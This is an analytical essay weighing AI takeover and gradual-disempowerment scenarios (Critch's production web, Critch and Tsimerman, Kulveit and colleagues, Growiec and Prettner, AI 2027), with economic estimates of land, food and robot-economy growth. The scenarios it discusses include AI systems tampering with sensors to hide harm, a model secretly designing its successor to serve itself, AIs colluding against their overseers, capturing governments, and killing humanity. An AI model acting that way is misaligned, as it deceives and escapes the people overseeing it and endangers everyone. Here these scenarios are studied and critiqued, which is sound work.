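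Critch and Krueger also describe how an economy might reach that point. Idealistic people set up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more efficient and transparent. Similar companies then appear in mining, oil drilling and forestry. Once these companies can sustain and expand an economy without people, humans have nothing left to trade and lose their influence over the companies. Most people can no longer bid for the resources they need to live. The companies' pollution and consumption then become dangerous unless the leading companies agree to provide people with something like welfare and environmental protection without getting anything in return.

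### The 2025 taxonomy and its dated story

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) later sorted such disasters into types, first by whether any one group is mainly accountable for creating the technology that does the harm. They class cases with no such group, including the production web, as "diffusion of responsibility".

Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?" The first question in their decision tree is whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the event is an unintentional omnicide. Intentional omnicides are sorted by whether the intent came from states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. An event that fits several categories goes into the first that matches. Intent to kill only some people also counts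 if almost everyone dies as a result.

The tree covers every possible case, but that does not make any branch likely. Critch and Russell had already pointed out that a taxonomy can be complete but useless, for example if it sorts disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. The 2025 paper also defines omnicide as the killing of all *or almost all* humans, so an omnicide need not cause extinction.

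Critch and Tsimerman illustrate the unintentional branch with a year-by-year story. By 2026, language models handle business correspondence in many industries, and customers who reach a human ask for a machine instead. In 2027 humanoid robots become common, and soon make up perhaps 2% of the humanoid figures in big cities. People befriend them because they listen patiently and keep secrets. By 2028 or 2029 people widely debate whether robots are conscious, and more and more jurisdictions grant some of them the same legal rights as people. AI systems first advise politicians and later hold office. In 2030, unionised robots enter the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon become the main producers and consumers, and outnumber human voters.

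The later events in the scenario are undated. In "more and more regions", solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than farming. Food runs short, and in some places pollution rises to levels that are toxic to people but harmless to machines. People protest, but they have no money or votes to support their demands, and when some turn violent, machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture, most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects.

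This ending is more specific than the one from 2021, because it names a use for the farmland and a cause of death. But the authors estimate only the share of robots on city streets, not the price of wheat, the area under solar panels or the number of people who still have food. They don't name the first country to give up farming or explain why its neighbours follow. They also don't explain why robots that gave their wages to charity, and that people valued as patient, trustworthy friends, would let those people starve. The omnicide is also partly intentional, since machines deliberately kill the protesters.

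The table shows, for each story, which of the six links in a catastrophe scenario the author argues for. "Argued" means that the author gives a reason, good or bad.

| Link | Production web, 2021 | Critch and Tsimerman, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A reason to keep building | Argued: firms that hold back lose to rivals | Argued: robots produce for other robots |
| 2. Growth on a planetary scale | Assumed | Assumed |
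| 3. A collision with human needs | Assumed | Argued briefly: panels earn more than crops |
| 4. People, laws and markets fail to stop it | Argued at length | Argued: people lose their votes and income |
| 5. Mass death by a named route | Assumed: resources run down | Named: mainly starvation |
| 6. Death of the last survivors | Assumed | Not claimed: "most remaining humans" die |

### Would AI systems warn their owners?

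Most of the early criticism concerned the fourth link. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what its owners want), asked Critch why the companies' AI systems would let this happen. He argued that systems that served their shareholders would have no reason to maximise production for its own sake. An AI chief executive that saw disaster coming could warn the board. And if food or oxygen ran short, AI systems that cared about their owners would work as hard to secure those as to secure electricity. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the story simply described AI that was misaligned in the usual way.

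Critch replied that the board would have given up its chance to listen. In the scenario, the AI chief executive always follows its instructions, and at first it checks its decisions with the directors. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to hold fewer, even if it warns that its decisions will drift from what they want. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back these meetings, but the boards can't reach an agreement.

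Christiano did not accept that such a system was aligned. He said that an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while knowingly leading them to their deaths is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He also doubted that competition would punish companies much for looking after people, because keeping people safe and comfortable costs little compared with what a highly automated economy produces. In his example, the average participant reinvests 99% of its income and a more generous one reinvests 95%. He estimated that the generous participant's share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. The fall is closer to a third if wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, but in both cases the generous participant ends up thousands of times richer.

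Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when a faction that cared only about power could gain a small lead and force others to copy it. Christiano asked for a concrete example of how such factions would work together well enough to overwhelm everyone else, and Critch did not give one that persuaded him.

Christiano made the stronger argument in this exchange. Critch's story requires a very large number of AI systems to see that their owners will die and carry on anyway, which is hard to explain by competition alone. Christiano did not think this made the future safe, and a week later he published a similar story in which people fail to align their AI systems. The machines build factories and solar farms that nobody understands, and eventually tamper with the sensors that would have revealed a disaster. His objection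 also doesn't cover people who own no shares and no AI. A loyal AI protects its owner, so these people would depend on the generosity of owners or on their governments.

### Would governments step in?

Governments already regulate pollution and decide what people may build on farmland. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that they would have every reason to act. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce a large part of the world's output, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much less than human extinction. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that they were going to die along with everybody else. Only a handful of powers would have to reach an agreement, and they could afford it.

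In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would loosen their control over AI step by step this century until humanity died out. By 2024, his estimate for a similar process had reached 50%. He thinks each step could be too small to prompt leaders to negotiate.

Critch and Krueger cite historical examples on both sides. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing trading algorithms helped to send American share prices plunging before people could work out what was happening.

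The loss of farmland is more like the ozone case. It takes years, shows up in satellite images and raises food prices early on. A country can gain by loosening its rules on AI companies, which might otherwise move abroad, but it has much less to gain by building over its own farmland while its voters still depend on it for food. Competition between countries better explains damage that crosses borders, such as toxic pollution, because each country gets the profit from its factories and shares the harm with others.

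Competition may also be weaker than Critch assumes. One reviewer, who thought the post among the most important ever written on AI risk, still found its view of markets unconvincing. Critch's companies nearly always make the most efficient change available, but large real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes rebel. The reviewer expected that a more detailed scenario could answer most of these objections, but any delay would still give governments longer to react.

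### How hard it would be to use up the water and oxygen

The three resources on Critch's list differ widely in how easily an economy could exhaust them. Solar farms could cover the world's cropland after 11 or 12 doublings of data centres' electricity use. Drinking water is harder to exhaust, because anyone with enough energy can make it from seawater. Modern desalination plants use about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so supplying eight billion people with 50 litres a day each would take around 58 gigawatts, roughly what the world's data centres used in 2025. An economy that drew 160 TW from solar farms on former cropland could provide this with less than a thousandth of its power, although pumping the water inland would take more energy. People would therefore die of thirst only if the machines' owners, or the machines themselves, withheld this small share of energy.

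Oxygen is by far the hardest to exhaust. The atmosphere contains about 1,200 trillion tonnes of it. In La Rinconada, a Peruvian mining town about 5,100 metres above sea level, people live with little more than half the oxygen pressure at sea level. Industry would have to remove roughly half of the world's oxygen, or 600 trillion tonnes, to reduce the oxygen pressure at sea level to what it is there.

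Burning fossil fuels currently consumes about 38 billion tonnes of oxygen a year. At that rate, removing half of the atmosphere's oxygen would take some 16,000 years, and the fuel would run out long before then. On a high estimate, all the coal, oil and gas in the ground contain about 10 trillion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would use only 3% of the oxygen. Covering every forest and field with solar panels would also remove little, because even if all living things and the organic matter in soil rotted, they would take up less than 1%. Rusting machinery would add little, since most iron comes from ore that contains oxygen, and rust only replaces what smelting took out.

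If the companies somehow found enough fuel to burn half of the air's oxygen within a century, they would release about 2,500 TW of heat throughout that time, more than a hundred times the world's current energy use. Waste heat of 1,900 TW would be enough to warm the planet as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. The fires would also raise carbon dioxide to around 7% of the air, unless something removed it, and people cannot survive for long at that concentration. Heat and poisoning would kill them well before they ran out of oxygen. The companies might prefer air with less oxygen because oxygen corrodes metal, but filling their buildings with nitrogen would be far cheaper.

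Loss of farmland is therefore the most credible of the three causes of death in Critch's 2021 story. Toxic pollution, which he names in his work before and after that story, is another possibility. Either would have to reach people who fish, herd animals in the mountains or live on stored food. Companies with enough machinery to do that could probably kill people faster in other ways. A reader of another copy of Critch's 2024 essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, raised this problem. If machines could replace the whole human economy within a decade or so, the reader expected someone to use the technology, deliberately or by accident, in a way that killed everyone before gradual depletion could.

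## Gradual disempowerment and the price of land

Critch and Tsimerman's story depends on land earning more under solar panels than under crops. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the economic reasoning behind such a story. It describes how humans could slowly lose influence over economies, governments and cultures that no longer need their work. As in Critch's production web, this could happen without any AI system rebelling.

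### Poverty in a growing economy

In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Kulveit and colleagues think this explains why markets mostly serve people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for money, and the customer does too. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, workers earn less, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

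The loss could stop at what "Gradual Disempowerment" calls relative disempowerment, where people live comfortably on shares or government payments but almost all economic activity serves AI operations that mean nothing to them. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though total output keeps growing. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which makes necessities more expensive. Supply chains for human goods also decay, because companies find more profitable things to make. A fertiliser plant, for example, has large fixed costs and may close once its remaining customers can't cover them. Goods that need little land or material, such as entertainment, could stay cheap even when people can't afford enough food.

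Kulveit and colleagues make similar arguments about governments and cultures, which they expect to serve people less once those institutions no longer depend on people. The claim about prices is separate and easier to test. The paper gives no figures for land, but comparing wheat with solar power shows what would have to happen for the claim to come true.

### Wheat and solar panels

A good European wheat field yields about 7.5 tonnes per hectare. At $200 a tonne, it earns $1,500 a year before costs. Solar panels on the same hectare, at 10 watts per square metre, would produce about 876 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $30,000 at $35 per megawatt-hour.

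Most of that $30,000 pays for the panels, so it is fairer to compare the rent each user can offer the landowner. American cropland rents for about $400 per hectare a year on average, and solar developers often offer $2,000 to $5,000. Solar developers can therefore already outbid wheat farmers by a factor of five or more.

Farmers keep most of their fields because electricity from more solar farms would have too few buyers. Solar farms on an area equal to 2% of the world's cropland would produce as much electricity as the world used in 2025. Long before that point, new panels would mostly add power at midday, when the grid already has plenty. Wholesale prices in California and Spain fall to zero or below on some sunny spring days, and a developer who expects such prices won't lease another field.

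Nearly unlimited demand from AI would remove this constraint. If data centres bought every megawatt-hour at a steady price, the thousandth solar farm in a region would earn as much as the first. Panels would keep spreading until wheat became scarce and expensive enough for farmers to match the rent solar farms pay. The table shows the wheat price at which farmers could match that rent, assuming that growing a hectare of wheat costs $1,100 before rent. A person living on wheat alone would eat about 250 kilograms a year.

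| Yearly rent per hectare | Wheat price per tonne | A year's wheat for one person |
|---|---|---|
| $400 (average American cropland now) | $200 | $50 |
| $5,000 (a high solar lease now) | about $810 | about $200 |
| $88,000 (landowners get 10 cents per kilowatt-hour) | about $11,900 | about $3,000 |

The last row is speculative. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, recovering the investment in five years requires earning about 90 cents per kilowatt-hour. Almost all of that now pays for chips and buildings. If robots made those cheaply while land stayed scarce, companies competing for sites might pay some of the savings to landowners. The row is based on an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour going to them. But competition could also lower the price of computing and leave less for landowners.

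At $810 a tonne, households in rich countries would pay more for bread but cope, since grain is a small part of the price of a loaf. People who already spend half their income on food would go hungry. Wheat prices roughly doubled in 2007–08, and food riots broke out in dozens of countries. In the last row, wheat alone would cost about $8 a day, and nearly half the world's people live on about that or less in total.

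Some responses would hold prices down. Farm animals eat about a third of the calories in the world's crops, and if grain became expensive, some of those calories would go to people instead. Companies can also grow edible bacteria on hydrogen made with electricity. If a kilogram of bacteria takes about 20 kilowatt-hours, the power would cost less than $3 even in the last row, compared with nearly $12 for a kilogram of wheat. But somebody would have to build factories to serve customers with little money, so decaying supply chains could matter as much as the price of land.

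Cheap AI services don't necessarily raise land prices. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models people who divide their money between goods from an automated sector, a fixed asset such as land, and everything else. Rents rise only if total spending on the automated goods falls. If the price of these goods halves and people buy the same amount, some of the savings go into bidding for land, but if people buy three times as much, they have less left for land and rents fall. However, the automated sector in Song's model uses no land. If it needs solar farms, buying three times as much from it also increases the demand for land. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this case.

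Broad statistics do not yet show a squeeze on land. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite research that puts natural resources' share of income below 5%, with little change over time. The scenario also assumes unlimited demand for power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that they share a premise, stated or not, of uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled when solar farms covered only a few per cent of cropland, food prices would hardly rise.

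### Comparative advantage and wages

Expensive food is dangerous only to people who can't earn enough to buy it, and economists have a standard reason to think that people would still find work. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in the task for which it gives up least. Suppose a robot can produce 100 engineering designs or clean 20 rooms in a day, while a person can produce one design or clean 10 rooms. In the time it takes to clean a room, the robot could produce five designs, but the person could produce only a tenth of one. If designs sell for $10 each, the robot's owner gives up $50 for every room the robot cleans, and would do better to pay a person anything less than that. The person could earn up to $500 a day from cleaning, compared with $10 from designing.

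Smith (2024) used this principle in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to argue that people may keep well-paid work however good AI becomes. His argument depends on a limit on the amount of AI that does not apply to people in the same way. In a later post, he gave two examples of such a limit, a shortage of computing power and restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use.

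The cleaner's wage depends entirely on such a limit. Suppose companies can add robots for $10 a day each, including power and land. They will keep adding robots until 100 designs sell for about $10, and a robot can then clean a room for 50 cents. The cleaner still has a comparative advantage in cleaning and earns far more from it than from designing, but the most anyone will pay is $5 a day. If enough wheat to live on costs $8 a day, a cleaner who works full-time and has no other income will starve.

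Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this objection in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. In his example, two countries make hot dogs and buns, and both save hours by trading even though one makes both products faster. The calculation depends on the assumption that both workforces continue to exist. He writes that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, because a horse's work is not always worth its hay. Nor did it make trading with Native Americans more profitable for Europeans than taking their land.

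Horses make a good comparison because they used so much land. In the early twentieth century, American farmers used about a quarter of their harvested cropland to feed horses and mules. When tractors and cars replaced most of the animals, farmers put the land to other uses.

An article on Econlib, an economics website, defends the optimistic view. It argues that computing will stay scarce relative to human labour, because chip components are approaching the size of atoms and cheaper computing creates new demand for land, capital and electricity. Such scarcity helps workers only if they don't need the scarce resource themselves. A shortage of chips makes robots expensive without raising food prices, but a shortage of land makes both robots and food expensive. A legal limit on land for data centres, like the one Smith mentions, would protect wages and keep food affordable.

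Even a selfish superintelligence might have reasons to keep people productive, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). If it stole everything today, people would be less able and willing to produce tomorrow, so it would do better to take a moderate share each year. It would also gain by leaving routine work to people and saving its resources for tasks only it could do. Both reasons hold only while people's output is worth more to the AI than the land needed to feed them.

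Recent formal models are attempts to identify when human earnings would collapse. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income collapses if the last tasks that require people disappear fast enough to outweigh two other effects. Technology raises labour income by making people more productive at the remaining tasks, and changes in the rest of the economy can raise it too.

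Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats the problem as a bargain between people and AI. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them no more than it would lose without them. If it can produce 90% of its output alone, it will give up at most 10% of the available resources. People who need 15% to live as well as they did before AI can't get that much by trading. Once the AI can produce everything alone, they get nothing by trading and can keep resources only by threatening it with heavy losses. Workers may gain little even while the AI depends on them, because those who offer the same thing undercut one another.

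Mohseni measures people's losses against their living standards before AI, so a loss could mean anything from a smaller home to starvation. An AI that could get everything it wanted without taking resources from people would leave them no worse off. The danger comes from an AI that can always use more land and energy to pursue its goals.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports an estimate by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that wages have roughly a 33% chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 67% chance within a century. Such a fall would kill only people who had nothing else to live on.

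### Ownership, transfers and zoning

Unlike horses, people can own the land that feeds them. If a solar developer offers a farmer $5,000 or even $88,000 a year for a hectare, the farmer can take the money or keep growing food. Rising land prices therefore help hundreds of millions of farming families, as long as the law recognises their ownership and the courts enforce it. They don't help tenants or most people in cities, and an owner who sells early and spends the money loses the protection. Local taxes can also undermine that protection, because a farmer charged a percentage of the land's market value may owe more than the crops earn.

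Shares give people a claim on the fastest-growing part of the economy, but most people own few or none. Growiec and colleagues measure inequality in the United States using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They favour "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in the economy's capital that they could not sell. A universal basic income funded by taxes on capital could distribute the proceeds in much the same way, but owners might move their capital abroad or lobby to keep the payments low.

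Land is easier to tax because nobody can move it abroad. In the last row of the table, the world's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland would earn about $140 trillion a year in rent, more than the world's output today. Wheat for eight billion people would cost about $24 trillion. A 17% tax on the rent would pay for it, because the prices that made food unaffordable would also make landowners very rich.

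Transfers like these fail if governments can't collect the money or don't want to share it. A poor country with little farmland and no AI companies would depend on the generosity of other countries. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would stay willing to share. A state funded by AI profits no longer needs productive citizens, and supporting them gives it power over them.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, compares such governments with oil states and recommends passing the tax before governments lose interest in their citizens. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend oil money on jobs, health care and subsidies for their citizens. Neither government answers to voters as a democracy does, so people can lose political influence without losing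 their income.

Land-use law can keep solar panels off farmland however much developers offer for it. China, for instance, has set a national minimum of about 120 million hectares of farmland. The rent on reserved land depends on what crops earn, since nobody may use it for anything else. Growing enough wheat for eight billion people would take about a sixth of the world's cropland (270 million hectares) at European yields, and about a third at average yields. Governments could allow panels on half of all farmland and still leave enough for a basic diet.

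Zoning fails if officials keep granting exemptions or if AI companies gain enough influence to rewrite the law. Governments sometimes divert land from food production too. American law requires fuel companies to blend biofuels into petrol, and about a third of the country's maize goes into ethanol. Zoning protects only people who can buy what the reserved land produces. Egypt imports much of its wheat, so its people depend on farmland rules in other countries. Exporting countries may keep their grain when prices rise, as India did when it banned most wheat exports in 2022.

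A landless worker in a country like Egypt would starve only if wages, government payments and foreign supplies all failed at once. That could happen to many people, especially if AI companies and their profits were concentrated in a few countries. In an ordinary famine, deaths reduce the demand for food, which lowers prices. In this scenario, prices would not fall much, because the machines' demand for power would keep land expensive however few people were left.

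Even so, high prices alone can't cause extinction, because they make landowners richer, and a landowner can always grow food. Killing the last farmers would require someone, or an AI, to take their land without paying. Growiec and colleagues describe how this might happen. People and AI systems own separate parts of the economy for a while, and the human part grows much more slowly. The two sides then come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and the AI ignores human property rights and sets people's incomes as it likes, perhaps at zero. No tax or zoning law would help at that point, and Growiec and colleagues compare policies on the assumption that the world avoids this outcome.

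### Growth and extinction in Growiec and Prettner's model

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner do model an AI takeover, and they ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. They start with four probabilities. AI that can do all human work arrives (p₁), takes over the main decisions (p₂) and has goals that conflict with human welfare (p₃). If its goals are good at first, it may still fail to correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The chance of doom, which here includes permanent disempowerment, is then

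p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is 50%, the result is about 19%. The authors use these numbers only as illustrations, because they know of no expert estimates for the separate steps.

Without an AI takeover, slow human decisions hold the economy back, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. After a takeover, growth depends on how fast computers and robots multiply, and could reach an estimated 20–30% a year. In the simplest extinction case, the AI acts like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, and people die at once. In another, it meets most human needs but not a vital one, such as fresh water or a survivable temperature. The danger can also build up as the economy grows, for example through pollution.

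Growiec and Prettner then imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and compares these futures. Suppose AI raises growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year. With the degree of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away.

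These answers depend heavily on the assumed level of risk aversion. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1 on the authors' scale raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 0.28% to about 45%. Well-being has no ceiling at 1, but at 1.5 it approaches one as people get richer, so even enormous wealth can't make up for much risk. The authors prefer the higher value because most studies of individual behaviour support it, but they admit nobody knows whether it also describes humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

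The model takes the chance of extinction as given and calculates whether it is worth accepting. It has no market for land, and energy never runs short, so nobody in it is outbid for farmland. People die because the AI allots them nothing or because its actions make the world unlivable. The results would be the same if farmland were unlimited, so they cannot show whether rising land prices could cause a famine.

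## AI 2027 and the spread of factories and solar panels

Property rights protect farmers only while somebody enforces them, and nobody does in one ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known scenarios of AI takeover. The story splits in late 2027. People keep control in the "slowdown" ending, but in the "race" ending a superintelligence covers the emptier parts of the planet with factories and solar panels, finds people in its way and kills everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a top-ranked forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

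### The race ending

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain lets an AI, Agent-5, make nearly all the company's decisions by 2028. The staff think Agent-5 is loyal, but its predecessor, Agent-4, secretly designed it to gather power and resources for Agent-4. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and governments waive the usual rules. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high salaries, and Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of the year, they produce a million robots a month.

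In 2029 the two countries make peace and agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations, but the two AIs have made a deal with each other and Consensus-1 serves the AIs. The zones become overcrowded, so governments around the world open more. People live on a luxurious universal basic income, most diseases have cures, and people trust the AI more with each week that passes without a betrayal.

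By early 2030 robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 then asks to build on land that people still control, and easily gets permission because it has captured governments and the media. For about three months it builds around them, "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much of an impediment, kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. By 2035 its machines have launched trillions of tons of material into orbit around the Sun.

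Unlike Critch's stories, this one has a definite cause of death, which isn't starvation, and it accounts for the last survivors. Its weak point is the motive, since few people live on the prairies and ice caps where the AI builds, and AI 2027 doesn't explain how people obstruct the work. In notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues write that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because it would lose almost nothing by starting to colonise space a few years later. They add that it could take its materials from Mercury and the asteroids if it wanted to preserve the Earth. An AI that patient, with so many other places to build, would gain little by clearing people off the land in 2030.

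The AI might instead kill people because they could still interfere, for example by building a rival AI. But in the story everyone already knows that the AIs could easily overpower humans. The authors also think it quite plausible that an AI like Agent-4 would care about people at least a little, which might be enough for it to leave them some farmland.

### How the authors wrote it, and what they now say about dates

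The authors wrote the scenario in chronological order, from the period up to mid-2025 through to an ending, then discarded it and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added the slowdown ending to show how things could go better from the same starting point. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

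AI 2027 gives two main reasons for its detail. Filling in the whole picture made the team notice questions it had missed, and specific predictions let readers check later who was right. The team says much of the project's value would have been lost if it had written only that a superintelligence would find some way to win. It admits that its forecasts are much less grounded after 2026, and compares guessing the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. The story becomes less detailed accordingly, covering much of 2027 month by month but giving the killing of humanity a single paragraph.

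When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Many readers nevertheless took the title as a firm prediction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the measures they could quantify. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they thought the true figure was closer to 75%.

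The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also moved its forecasts earlier during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's estimates slightly. The independent evaluator METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping. On METR's figures, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down.

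These milestones all concern software. They show that the first half of the scenario may not be far off schedule, but not how soon robots could fill the prairies with factories and solar panels. The scenario allows about two and a half years between superintelligence and the killing, and what happens in that time depends on steel, glass, ships and building sites.

### How fast a robot economy could double

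An "intelligence explosion" is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The industrial explosion is the physical equivalent, in which robots and factories make more robots and factories. *AI 2027* refers readers to a short discussion of it by the research group Forethought. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, covers it at greater length and divides it into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules) speeds up growth further. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* go through the first two stages.

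*AI 2027* bases the start of its build-out on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft and tanks. In its scenario, superintelligences convert factories to making robots about five times faster. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941 and reached a rate of one aircraft an hour in 1944. At five times the speed, those three years would take about seven months.

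The Second World War is a fair precedent for rapid conversion. American production of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. Growth slowed to about 12% in the last of those years, after the country had diverted most of the workers and metal it could spare. Converting existing factories lets an economy grow quickly at first, but to keep doubling after that, the robots have to produce their own materials, machines and power.

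A million robots a month would be about 22 times the rate in 2024, when factories around the world installed about 540,000 industrial robots. If each robot weighed 70 kilograms, a month's production would weigh less than 1% as much as the cars and lorries the world makes in a month. There would be plenty of metal, but precision gears, motors and chips would be harder to find.

AI 2027 offers several comparisons for how fast the economy could grow after the conversion. The world economy doubles about every twenty years, and the fastest-growing countries have doubled theirs in less than ten. Tesla's factory in Shanghai makes 750,000 cars a year, weighing about 1.5 million tons in total, and AI 2027 estimates that the building weighs well under a million tons. A factory can therefore produce its own weight in less than a year, and AI 2027 suggests that a fully robotic economy could do the same.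 Plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. The most extreme comparison is to something like an inedible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

The car factory comparison leaves out most of what a factory needs. Tesla buys steel, glass and chips, and its suppliers rely on mines, power stations and ports that would also have to double. The world's buildings, machines and infrastructure are worth roughly three or four times its annual output. At that ratio, an economy would take two to three years to double if it reinvested all its output and its equipment never wore out. Robots could shorten this by working all night and by making machinery more cheaply.

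Another estimate is based on energy. A solar panel in a fairly sunny place takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. With today's technology, a solar-powered industry that put all its energy into making more panels would therefore double in about eight months.

The biological comparisons are much weaker evidence. Real algae can double in a day, but they don't cover the oceans, because they run short of nutrients and other organisms eat them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that animals show that physical things can double very fast, but doubts that this is much evidence about AI. It argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI will become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. The only public exception it names is work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an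 economy with abundant robot labour. He found that the system could double in weeks.

The choice between weeks, months and years matters enormously. Suppose a robot economy starts with 1,000 square kilometres of factories and solar farms, about 200 times the area of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, and its land use grows in step with its output.

| Doubling time | Growth in three years | Area after three years |
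|---|---|---|
| 20 years (the world economy now) | 1.1-fold | 1,100 km² |
| 3 years (within Growiec and Prettner's range for growth after an AI takeover) | 2-fold | 2,000 km² |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 8,000 km² |
| 7.6 months | 27-fold | 27,000 km² |
| 3 months | 4,100-fold | 4.1 million km², a quarter of the world's cropland |
| 1 month | 69 billion-fold | The whole surface of the Earth after 19 months |

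*AI 2027* gives the zones a doubling time of about a year if they had to supply themselves, and a shorter one because they can trade with the human economy. It also says that economic growth in its story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold. That would shorten a doubling time of twenty years to 7.6 months.

An economy that doubles every 7.6 months grows too slowly for the spread AI 2027 describes. A tenth of the ocean is 36 million square kilometres. Even if the robot economy began with as much land as all the world's towns and cities, roughly a million square kilometres, it would need just over five doublings to cover that area. Those would take more than three years, but less than two years pass in the story between the first zones and early 2030. One possible reply is that the zones are thinly built, or that the robot economy grows much faster than the average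 for the whole economy. To get from 1,000 square kilometres to a tenth of the ocean in 15 months, it would have to double every month.

### Kaveh and the supply chains

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, complains mainly that extinction scenarios lack physical detail. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) says that their writers try to prove that superintelligence is possible and could be misaligned, then treat the rest as easy. He says they spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". He has always assumed that machines could surpass the best humans, but he wants to know whether, how and why they would kill nearly everyone.

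Kaveh suspects that AI 2027 treats the physical world as something to hack, like a computer. He argues that a superintelligence could not copy the world's supply chains overnight, and that moving enough material around the planet to build a machine civilisation would take a long time. He also thinks that nobody could prepare a worldwide attack without being caught. In chess, you can be sure that a much better player will beat you even if you can't predict how, but Kaveh thinks this reasoning fails in the physical world, where materials run short and events are often unpredictable.

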